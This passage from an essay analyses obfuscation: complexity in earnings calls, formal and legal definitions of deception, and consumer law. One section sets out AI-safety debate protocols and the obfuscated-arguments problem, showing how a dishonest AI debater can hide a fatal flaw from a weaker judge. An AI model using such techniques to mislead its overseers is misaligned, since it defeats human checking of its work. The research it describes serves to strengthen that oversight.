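The business terms include the company's size, debt, acquisitions and research spending. The predicted score is the "information" component, and the residual e is the "obfuscation" component. If the regression predicts 16 for a call and the manager scores 18, the obfuscation component is 2.

Bushee and colleagues studied 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011. They compared the two components with a measure of illiquidity, which is how far a share's price moves for each dollar traded. Shares tend to be less liquid when some traders know more than others, because those who know less become wary of trading.

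Without the split, more complex prepared presentations were associated with lower liquidity, but more complex answers to questions were associated with higher liquidity. With the split, the information component was associated with higher liquidity and the obfuscation component with lower liquidity, in both presentations and answers. Arnold (2018), in a digest of the study, puts the loss of liquidity from the obfuscation component at up to 12% for median values.

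The opposite signs are good evidence that the two components measure different things. If much of the obfuscation had been counted as information, or the reverse, the two would have looked more alike. The results also held when the researchers compared calls by the same manager and controlled for jargon, tone and word count. They also ran placebo tests in which they replaced the call's language with that of another company's call or matched it to a random day.

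Huang and Bushee re-estimated the split on 71,648 calls from 2006 to 2016. The obfuscation component had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, equivalent to adding nearly four words to every sentence. In a smaller sample of almost 30,000 calls, companies whose managers had a high obfuscation component tended to have lower earnings growth the following year and worse share returns in the days around the call. Earnings growth tended to be higher when the information component was high. This fits the idea that managers choose complexity partly according to the news they have to report.

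The residual can rank calls by obfuscation, but it can't show how much obfuscation there is in total, because regression residuals average zero by construction. If every manager added ten needless words to every sentence, the regression would absorb them into its constant, and the average obfuscation component would still be zero.

The residual also contains everything the regression leaves out, such as a manager's natural way of speaking or real complexity in the business that the controls miss. Missed complexity may be common. Loughran and McDonald argue in *Measuring Firm Complexity* that most existing measures of a company's complexity cover only one dimension and are often misspecified. An honest manager of an unusually complicated company could therefore look evasive.

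The Fog index counts "company" and "dividend" as complex words because they have three syllables, and "swap" and "tranche" as simple ones. A manager could lower the score by using more of the terms a lay investor is least likely to know.

The analysts' language isn't independent of the manager's either. Huang and Bushee assume that managers who want to inform analysts encourage them to keep asking complex questions, while managers who don't will discourage them. This assumption supports treating complex questions as a sign of information, but it also implies that managers have some control over the benchmark for their own language. If a confusing presentation leads analysts to ask long, complicated questions, the regression will count part of the confusion as information.

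Analysts are also expert readers who speak the industry's language, and nobody has shown that their wording is the easiest available to understand. If managers and analysts could both have discussed the same business in plainer terms without losing information, the call was harder for lay investors to understand than it needed to be, and this benchmark can't detect that.

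## Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

A sender can state a false argument in full, with every step in plain words, and still conceal the error because finding the one wrong step would take the receiver too much work. AI safety researchers have studied this case closely because they hope to use arguments between AI systems to check work that people can't check themselves.

### Debate before a weaker judge

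Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The first system gives an answer and splits its justification into subclaims. The second picks a subclaim to contest, the first splits that one, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes the step that calls a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the live system uses, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

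If every claim splits in two, 20 rounds lead from the original answer to one of about a million small steps, and the judge checks only that step. But the opponent must pick a false subclaim every time. After one wrong choice, the debate moves to a part of the argument that is entirely true, and the judge will side with the wrong system. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which would never choose wrongly.

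### An error that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of debate in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a fast test which shows that it does, without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

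1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater splits each range again, and the judge ends up with a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

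Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is sound. They were more worried about arguments that can't be exposed this way, and they give a general recipe for making them.

Suppose both debaters know from a failed trial that a product is unsafe, but not which part failed. To argue that it is safe, the dishonest debater claims:

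1. The bolts are sound.
2. If the bolts are sound, the product is safe.

The first claim is false if the bolts are faulty, and the second is false if they are sound. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false. If the bolts are as likely to be sound as faulty, the opponent can only guess which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again similarly, using another fact that nobody in the debate knows. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

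Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 90% chance of missing the flaw. An honest argument would always pass the same check. If the judge started at even odds, finding no errors in 100 steps would raise the probability that the argument is honest only to about 53%.

Honest arguments often have this form. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, less than half of the tree contained around 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. They considered whether a judge could reject arguments that don't match how the debater reached the answer. But an expert who relied on trained intuition has to construct a separate argument for a lay judge.

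One response is to make the debaters write down the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. But this removes the reason for splitting the argument, which was to let the debaters skip most of it.

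### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim, only to say how likely each one is. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability p that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether p is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
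3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A trusted random draw makes each subclaim true or false with those probabilities. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must hold", turns the results into 1 or 0 for the original claim.
5. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result minus p. If it said "too high", it receives p minus the result. The estimator's payoff is the exact opposite.
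6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that subclaim as the new p.
7. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the human verdict counts most. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability.

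Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give the original claim a probability of 0 and treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. In ordinary debate, the estimator would have had to name the false subclaim, and would have been right one time in ten.

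Step 3 covers how the subclaims depend on each other because the estimator's probabilities would otherwise be inconsistent. If the ten subclaims were independent, all of them would hold about 35% of the time, which doesn't fit a probability of 0 for the original claim.

### What the theorem guarantees

The prover can benefit from a false answer only if it can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can always prevent this, using a form of computational indistinguishability that considers only tests built from the prover's strategy. Their construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever a test separates these probabilities from the truth by at least δ on average, the construction adjusts them to close that gap. For three subclaims and δ = 0.1, it needs at most 7,200 adjustments.

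The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim, and let ρ be a limit on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If an honest prover can keep within that limit and answer every subclaim correctly, then on all but a small share of questions

average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

however much computing power the estimator has. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that ensures

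average reward < P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin of error. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 on those questions, while one that is right half the time can be held to little more than 1/512. Training a prover to maximise its reward should therefore favour correct answers.

For a question of length n, the estimator needs a circuit whose size is at most proportional to

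q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where each gate can consult the prover's strategy. This is manageable in theory if q is a small constant. With ten subclaims, though, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists, because constructing one this way requires the true answers, which nobody could afford to compute. In practice, training would have to find it.

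The estimator must also be able to use any information the prover has. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving says that the guarantee fails if the prover is stronger than the estimator or very different from it, because the prover might then have information about a flaw that the estimator can't detect.

### Honest arguments that fail the stability condition

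The limit ρ is the stability condition. A split meets it if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the original claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. When ten subclaims must all hold, ρ can't be less than 10, because making exactly one of them false at random changes each subclaim's probability by 0.1 and the original claim's by 1. (The 2025 version defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability.)

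Now suppose the prover is honest and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same estimates as before, 0 for the original claim and 90% for each subclaim. It is completely wrong about the original claim but only 0.1 off on any subclaim the prover might pick. After three such rounds, its error is 0.001. The prover could still gain overall if the stakes grew tenfold each round, but the reward for a correct answer would then be so small that it would take thousands of debates to notice.

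The estimator gives the same numbers for honest and dishonest arguments, and the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol excludes "certain delicate, yet correct arguments". In the 2025 discussion, Barnes says it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, including every proof that needs all its steps, and doesn't solve her original examples. Her objection seems right. The protocol stops dishonest provers from winning with obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't help an honest prover whose only argument looks obfuscated.

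An honest prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. A conclusion that needs most of 20 independent tests to be right can survive a few bad ones, and Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. But a judge may find it hard to tell whether evidence is independent, and 20 tests that use the same faulty thermometer are closer to one test than to 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematics, which would leave only the less exact claims to debate.

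Barnes hopes for a protocol that tests whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. That would allow the proof about RSA-2048, because someone who knows the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct. It would still exclude the claims about ranges of factors. Nobody has yet designed such a protocol.

### Checking sensitivity first

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showed that stability is the same as a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which measures how well a few errors that change the outcome can hide among the subclaims. They use the example of a claim that is true if most published papers in a field are correct and support it:

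| Argument | Fewest errors that overturn it | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | at least 26% | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | at least 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps must hold | 1 | at least 1% | 99 |

The third column gives the chances when the conclusion is false and the checker picks only from the papers or steps the argument relies on.

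In their protocol, the first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. The second debater calculates the sensitivity, and if it exceeds ρ, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the outcome, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human checks the last claim reached.

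If the original answer is wrong, each debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching the error, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. Suppose every claim splits into 99, ρ is at most 4, and there are three levels. The full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but 300 debates would catch a wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The second debater needs to judge only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether they are true.

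However, the new protocol doesn't admit any more honest arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, a checker who is right 99% of the time must examine at least 0.98 × ρᵈ of those claims. This applies to any checker whose only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask.

A similar limit applies without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, let a single AI system prove its answer to a verifier who checks a few of the human judgments behind it. One of their methods requires that the answer stay the same if a small share of those judgments is wrong. If it takes errors in more than 1% of them to change the answer, 500 random checks will expose a false answer over 99% of the time. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because if the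 result depends on every judgment, the verifier has to check them all.

### A criterion without intent

These results suggest a definition of concealment in an argument that doesn't depend on the sender's intent. An argument can hide an error from a receiver if its structure would force her to check more claims than she is able to. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, she needs to check at least about 63 claims to be right 99% of the time. If all 99 subclaims must hold at each level, she needs to check about 951,000. A receiver who can check 1,000 claims could rely on the first argument but not the second.

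If the sender's budget is large enough to find the flaw and the receiver's isn't, the sender can steer the debate away from it. If neither can find it, the sender may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, or may sincerely believe the whole argument. The criterion treats these senders alike because they could publish the same text.

This test is therefore better suited to deciding whether to rely on an argument than whether to blame someone for it. An honest engineer whose safety case requires all 1,000 of its steps to hold would fail, even if no shorter or more stable case existed. But an honest sender needs only one stable argument, and these protocols reward senders who have one for using it rather than a fragile argument.

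## Definitions of deception when the receiver's inference is limited

Blaming a sender for an undecodable truth requires a definition of deception, in addition to showing that nobody should rely on that truth. Most definitions of deception refer to what the sender was trying to do. Formal definitions usually also assume that the receiver draws every correct inference from what she sees, so they need changes to apply to a buyer with an hour to read a contract.

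### Belief and intention read from behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines deception in a causal game, a diagram whose arrows show which events, choices and payoffs depend on which. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A sender deceives a target about a claim if

1. the sender intentionally causes the target's decision,
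2. the target falsely believes the claim, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

This definition of deception can apply to a machine because it describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. A sender intends an outcome if the outcome explains the sender's choice, meaning the sender would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

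In their example, a signaller is strong nine times in ten, and a target wants to attack only a weak one. The signaller gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, even a weak signaller defends, and the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It therefore counts as believing that the signaller is strong, and the signaller has deceived it.

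Suppose a seller earns $100 from each sale and encrypts the answer for every product, which costs $1 more than writing it plainly. This product is unsafe. The buyer would gain $10 from a safe product and lose either $1,000 or $4 from an unsafe one.

If she could lose $1,000, she walks away, as she would if she had seen that the product was unsafe. She believes nothing false, so the seller has only concealed the fact. If she could lose only $4, buying at even odds is worth $3 on average (0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $4), so she buys, as she would if she had seen that the product was safe. By the definition, she falsely believes it is safe. If she had been certain to buy, the seller would have written plainly and saved the dollar, so the seller intended the purchase. The same ciphertext is therefore concealment in the first case and deception in the second, although both buyers learn equally little from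 it.

That verdict is hard to accept, because the second buyer knows she is gambling. It arises because she has only two choices. If she can name a price, she will offer up to $3, but she would offer up to $10 if she had seen that the product was safe. She no longer acts as though she had seen this, so she no longer counts as believing it. A buyer who skims the long contract, finds no warning and feels sure that the product is safe would offer $10 and still count as deceived. A behavioural definition can tell ignorance from false belief only if the receiver's choices are fine enough to show the difference.

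### Lying, deceiving and doing damage

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes between lying, deception and damage. A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and that meaning is false. It is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth, and damaging if another message would have led her to a better decision.

Let μ(·|m) be the receiver's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive in a given state of the world if there is another message n, after which she would give the true state some probability, such that

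μ(·|m) = p × μ(·|n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is less than 1 and ρ gives the true state no probability at all. Her beliefs after m are then a diluted version of what they would have been after n. For the unsafe product, the plain sentence would make the buyer certain of the truth, and the ciphertext leaves her at 50%, so p is 0.5 and the ciphertext is deceptive. It is damaging only if she buys. With $1,000 at risk, she walks away whichever message she gets.

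If a ciphertext's accepted meaning is the sentence it encrypts, the seller has told the whole truth and still deceived the buyer. This can't happen in Sobel's basic model, where the whole truth always gives a rational receiver accurate beliefs. But Sobel assumes there is only one way to describe each set of facts, which leaves out the choice between an easy presentation and a hard one. To cover that choice, μ has to represent what a receiver with a limited budget would believe after each presentation.

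Like the cheapest-form test, Sobel's definition compares a message with the alternatives the sender had, not with the receiver's prior beliefs. A sender who had no better message therefore does not deceive, however hard the message is to decode. A comparison with prior beliefs would not count the ciphertext as deceptive, because the ciphertext leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged. Sobel rejects that comparison partly because it can leave a sender with no way to avoid deceiving.

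Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask what happens when lying and deceiving have separate costs. Their sender's payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

where r is the report, P(r) is the receiver's estimate of the true state θ after reading it, and s is what the sender knows about θ. The language is imperfect, so the literally truthful report is s + x, where x is noise. The cost of lying is c, and the cost of deceiving is e.

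The two costs pull in opposite directions. Suppose the sender knows θ exactly, and θ and x both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their formulas then give:

| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.06 | 28% |

A high deception cost makes the sender filter out the noise, but the receiver then responds more strongly to reports, which makes exaggeration more tempting. A high lying cost makes the sender stick to the literal wording, including the noise. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient way to get nearly full disclosure is to punish deception heavily and tolerate some lying.

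That advice relies on a receiver who expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, so a receiver who takes reports literally would do badly under it. A penalty for lying also doesn't apply to the seller's ciphertext or long contract, since both are true, but a penalty for deception can, because it depends on the gap between what the buyer believes and what the seller knows.

### Why an unreadable message can be bad news

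A fully rational buyer can defend against encryption without decoding anything. Suppose products are worth $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, all equally likely, and each seller can state the value in a plain sentence that buyers can verify. If every seller encrypted the value instead, buyers would offer the average, $550. Sellers of products worth $600 or more would then do better to write plainly. Buyers would realise that the remaining products were worth $500 or less and would offer $300, so sellers of products worth $400 and $500 would write plainly too. This continues until buyers offer only $100 for a product whose value is encrypted.

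A buyer who can't decode a message can still notice that it is unreadable, ask who would send it, and infer that the seller may have something to hide. Economists call this unravelling. The idea comes from models in which senders can withhold facts but not lie, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Because the buyer can learn from the form of the message, a measure of extraction cost that leaves form out will overstate how well the seller has hidden the fact.

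Unravelling requires the buyer to know that the seller knew the value, chose the form afterwards and had a plain form available. Honest complexity undermines the last of these. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their products are worth, have no way to write plainly. Unreadable products then sell for about $464. A seller who could write plainly will do so if the product is worth $500 or more, but will gain by hiding one worth $400 or less. Honest complexity therefore gives obfuscators cover even when buyers reason perfectly. (The economist Ronald Dye built a model on this principle in 1985, with managers who sometimes cannot disclose.)

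### Receivers who miss the inference

Linhares and Monte (2025) note in *Strategic Obfuscation* that senders in laboratory experiments obfuscate. Some of the assumptions behind unravelling must therefore often fail, and economists have built models that drop different ones.

David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel drop the assumption that the receiver knows how the sender's behaviour varies with circumstances. In the example that Sobel retells, two players meet twice in a game where Row's gain is Column's loss. Half of Row players always play Up. The rest are strategic, and play Up in the first round and Down in the second. Column knows that strategic players choose Up half the time overall, but not that they do so in the first round. When Row opens with Up, Column puts the chance that he always plays Up at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The true chance is still 1/2, because every Row player opens with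 Up. Because of this overestimate, she prepares for another Up and loses 5 points on average in the second round, when she could have lost 2.5.

A buyer with this limitation might know how many sellers use long contracts, but not that sellers of dangerous products use them more often. She would conclude nothing from a contract's length, so unravelling would never start.

*Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (Benthall and Chuang, 2018) instead limits what a player can do with what she observes. Its games are diagrams much like Ward's, but each player can choose only procedures of a given complexity. In one game, two players see the same string of random bits and try to name the number of 1s. The first player's procedure may take longer for longer strings, so she can count the 1s. The second gets a fixed number of steps however long the string is, so he mostly has to guess,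 even though he has the same information. If both are right they split the prize, and since she is always right, he can never win all of it.

This limit alone doesn't help the seller much. Refusing any contract longer than 30 pages takes very little effort, and a buyer who does so gets most of the protection of unravelling without reading anything.

In *A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication* (Vartiainen 2009), every player can work out anything, but more complicated plans cost more. Alice and Bob want to choose the same action from a 100-by-100 grid without Eve choosing it too. Alice publicly announces a row, Bob publicly announces a column, and both take the action where the two meet. Alice knows her own row, so she has to prepare only for Bob's 100 possible columns, but Eve would have to prepare for all 10,000 combinations. If each possibility costs 0.0001 and success is worth 1,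 Alice's preparation costs 0.01, while full preparation would cost Eve the entire prize. If preparation were free, Eve could copy Alice's plan, and no public message would be safe.

A buyer may likewise be able to decode a contract but find it not worth the effort. The answer was worth $5 on average to the buyer with $1,000 at risk, so a seller who makes decoding take $6 worth of effort will keep her from looking. This conceals the answer without deceiving her, because she knows she doesn't have it.

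Linhares and Monte instead have the sender choose the form before learning the fact. As in their startup example, the firm sets the price of learning in advance, so the buyer cannot infer the product's quality from that price. If she would gain B from a good product and lose C from a bad one, she buys without learning anything when she thinks the probability that it is good is above C/(B + C). For a gain of $10 and a loss of $4, that threshold is about 29%, so a buyer who thinks good and bad are equally likely will buy if learning is too expensive.

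Below that threshold, the firm can profit from letting the buyer learn a little. Suppose one product in 20 is good, and she gains $10 from a good product and loses $1 on a bad one. If she learned nothing, she would never buy, and if she were fully informed, she would buy 5% of the time. If the firm sets the price of learning at about $2.40 a bit, Linhares and Monte's model predicts that she will buy about 14% of the time, and that about three-quarters of her purchases will be bad. She accepts this because a bad purchase loses her only $1 and certainty is expensive. Linhares and Monte point out that a replacement policy that reduces the buyer's loss can encourage obfuscation, and that withdrawing it can push the firm towards transparency.

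This firm doesn't know that a particular product is bad, so it isn't deceiving anyone by the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to know or believe that the claim is false. It can still meet Ward's third condition, which requires only that the sender not believe the claim.

### Complexity that might be informative

A complex document can also tell readers more than a simple one. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a manager who has news about a firm and can disclose it in three ways:

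- A simple disclosure is one that every investor can read, but it may lose the detail that matters.
- An informative complex disclosure gives sophisticated investors the full news and tells the others nothing directly.
- An obfuscated disclosure is padded with irrelevant detail, so even sophisticated investors may not find the news.

Unsophisticated investors can see that a document is complex, but can't tell whether it is informative or obfuscated. Suppose half of investors are sophisticated, a simple disclosure conveys the news 30% of the time, and an obfuscated one conveys it to sophisticated investors 30% of the time. For each extra dollar of good or bad news, the share price then moves an average of 50 cents after an informative complex disclosure, 30 cents after a simple one, and 15 cents after an obfuscated one.

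Managers with very good news give the full technical account to get the strongest reaction, those with very bad news obfuscate to get the weakest, and those in between keep it simple. Some managers have no choice of form, which prevents unravelling. Aghamolla and Smith found the predicted U-shape in US quarterly reports, where firms with the best and worst market reactions wrote the most complex text. The differences were small, however. When firms were sorted into ten groups by market reaction, the groups' average Fog scores were within roughly 0.2 points of each other.

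Their model always has an equilibrium in which investors welcome complexity on average, because managers keep their reports simple only when the news is somewhat bad. Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, objects that this doesn't match how markets respond, and proposes a simpler model. In it, a firm is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 million. A simple report can show only that the value is above average. A complex, informative report reveals the exact value three times in four, and otherwise nobody can read it.

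In equilibrium, managers of firms worth less than $50 million obfuscate, those with firms worth between $50 million and about $67 million report simply, and the rest attempt the full account. Some of those attempts fail, and one unreadable report in seven comes from a manager who was trying to inform investors. Investors therefore value a firm with an unreadable report at about $33 million. The obfuscators' firms are worth only $25 million on average, so they gain from resembling the honest managers whose reports failed.

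### Putting a budget into a causal definition

These models suggest a way to test whether a sender chose a form because it was hard to decode. It combines Ward's causal games with Benthall and Chuang's restricted procedures:

1. Restrict the receiver to procedures that fit within her budget.
2. Work out which of the available forms the sender prefers when dealing with this receiver.
3. Let the receiver decode every form at no cost, leave everything else unchanged, and work out the sender's preference again.

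If the sender strictly prefers the hard form in step 2 but not in step 3, the sender chose it because the receiver couldn't decode it. That is intentional concealment. It is also deception if the receiver ends up with a false belief that the sender doesn't share. For sellers choosing between the long contract and a plain sentence that is slightly cheaper to write, the test gives these results:

| Seller | Buyer can't decode the contract | Buyer can decode it | Intent to conceal |
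|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to hide the danger | prefers the contract | prefers the sentence | yes |
| Needs exact terms for a court | prefers the contract | prefers the contract | no |
| Doesn't care about cost or sales | no preference | no preference | no |
| Careless | reuses an old contract | reuses an old contract | no |

The patient who encrypts an email to a doctor would also show intent to conceal, so intent alone doesn't prove wrongdoing.

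Step 2 requires a strict preference because of the indifferent seller. If intention required only a willingness to switch once the outcome was guaranteed, this seller would always count as having it, because they were willing to switch all along. But the seller's indifference leaves buyers no better informed, and Sobel's definition still counts the contract as deceptive because a better message was available.

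The careless seller also passes, which seems right if the question is blame. But some careless choices persist because they work, and one may be a prospectus style that fund managers copy from competitors. If investors could decode it, no manager's reasoning would change at first, but the style would stop working and managers would stop copying it. For Sahbane and colleagues, any system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects is an agent. By that standard, an industry could conceal fees on purpose even if nobody in it meant to.

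A sender can also misjudge the receiver. An engineer selling a product may write a contract that other engineers could decode in minutes and assume that buyers can too. The contract then conceals information from buyers without the engineer intending it, although the engineer may be at fault for not checking. Another seller may try to conceal a danger by scattering it through a contract, but fail because the buyer has software that finds it in seconds. When the two parties' beliefs differ, Sobel judges deception by the sender's beliefs, and notes that the intent to deceive may then not match the result. Intent should therefore be tested against the receiver the sender had in mind, and concealment against the actual one.

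The test can miss intent when a seller has two motives. Suppose reusing the long contract is $1 cheaper than writing a plain sentence and also hides a danger that would lose the seller a $100 sale if buyers knew about it. If buyers could decode the contract, the seller would lose the sale with either wording but would still use the contract to save the dollar, so the test detects no intent. Ward's version, which holds the buyer's decision fixed, gives the same wrong answer. The test should be whether the seller would have chosen the contract even if it had cost slightly more than the sentence.

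Nobody can rerun a seller's decision with a more capable buyer, but many sellers deal with both more and less capable buyers. If a seller gives professional buyers a one-page warning and everyone else only the long contract, that is good evidence that the seller would have treated an ordinary buyer differently had that buyer been more capable. With software agents, researchers can rerun the decision directly. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible setting of two small games, though they warn that such a check might become intractable for larger games.

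## Whose computational budget should count

The candidate definition of concealment leaves the reference budget, B, open. Suppose the seller sends the long contract to 100,000 possible buyers. As before, an hour's reading gives a lay buyer 0.531 bits about whether the product is safe, and a week's work, about 40 hours, gives a capable reader the full bit. The verdict on the contract depends on whose budget counts:

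| Whose budget | What it allows | Verdict on the long contract |
|---|---|---|
| The actual receiver | whatever this buyer has | varies from buyer to buyer |
| The average member of the audience | an hour | partly disclosed |
| The weakest foreseeable receiver | ten minutes | concealed |
| An expert | a week | disclosed |
| The audience pooling its effort | 100,000 hours | disclosed, if someone organises the work |
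| Any polynomial-time reader | no fixed amount | none |
| A receiver with an AI system | an hour and the system | partly disclosed in 2023, perhaps disclosed by late 2026 |

### The actual buyer and the average one

The best reason to use the actual receiver's budget is that she has to make the decision. If she learned nothing from the contract, it doesn't help her that someone else could have. The standard works well when the sender can find out how much the receiver can work out. For example, a doctor who explains an operation to one patient can see that he is tired and check what he has understood.

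A seller with 100,000 buyers can't do this. Some buyers have an hour to read the contract and others have a month, so the same contract would be honest towards some and not others, and the seller might never learn which. If a buyer's budget is the time she chooses to spend, she could also put the seller in the wrong by refusing to read, because a document she never opened would count as concealing everything in it from her. A narrower version would count only limits that the sender knew about or could easily have discovered.

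European law instead uses an imagined reader. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches or targets. The recitals describe this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. LexisNexis's *CJEU clarifies 'average consumer', information duties, aggressive or misleading practices* (2024) describes the average consumer as a notional person who serves as an objective yardstick. A seller therefore has to know what buyers are generally like without having to assess each buyer's abilities.

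Article 7 of the directive also treats hiding important information, or presenting it unclearly, as a misleading omission if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision. That comes much closer to covering the long contract than the rule in *Macquarie* does.

"Average" can mislead if it means the arithmetic mean. If nine out of ten buyers have half an hour to decode a contract and the tenth has 40 hours, the mean is almost four and a half hours. A contract that takes four hours to decode would pass, although 90% of buyers couldn't decode it in the time they have. The directive avoids this problem because its recitals state that the test is not statistical and that courts have to judge how a typical consumer would react. A numerical standard could instead set the share of the audience that must be able to decode the fact.

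### Cognitive limits and vulnerable groups

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered how capable the average consumer is. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian competition authority objected. According to a case note by Hinrichs, an Italian court asked whether the definition of the average consumer should rest on more than *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, given research on the limits of human reasoning.

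The Court didn't adopt that vocabulary, but it accepted much of the point. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, the Court held that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even a reasonably well-informed consumer's decisions. It added that a risk of bias doesn't always distort behaviour enough to matter.

The buyer who skims the long contract, finds no warning and concludes that the product is safe makes a common mistake, so after *Compass Banca* a court could suppose that the average consumer would make it too. Someone would still have to show that the contract was likely to change consumers' decisions. The judgment doesn't specify how many minutes of reading to expect of them.

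The case for using the weakest foreseeable receiver is that people with small computational budgets are the easiest to exploit. A contract that fools only one buyer in a hundred can still be very profitable if the seller knows where to find such buyers. But among 100,000 people, some can't read. No text would pass, so the standard couldn't distinguish a seller who tried to be clear from one who didn't.

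Article 5(3) of the directive applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, in a way the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee. A court judges the practice from the perspective of that group's average member, not its weakest. Ondrejová (2025), in *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC*, describes this provision as a corrective to the average-consumer standard. Lack of time is not among the three listed grounds, although a parent with ten free minutes may have a much smaller computational budget than a healthy pensioner with a free week.

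### Regulating the text instead of the reader

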